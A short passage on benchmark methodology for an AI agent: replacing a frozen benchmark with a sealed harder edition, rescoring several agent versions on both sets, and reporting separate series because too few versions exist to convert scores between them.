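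Running both benchmarks also makes the frozen one easier to replace. Well before the agent reaches the frozen benchmark's ceiling, the team can draw an extra rolling edition, add harder tasks, and seal it instead of releasing it for development. The team then runs V0, the current version and one or two versions in between on both the old and new frozen sets. If the gains differ, the team should report two separate series with the overlapping results. Joining them into one line would require converting scores between the sets, and three or four versions are too few to estimate that conversion.
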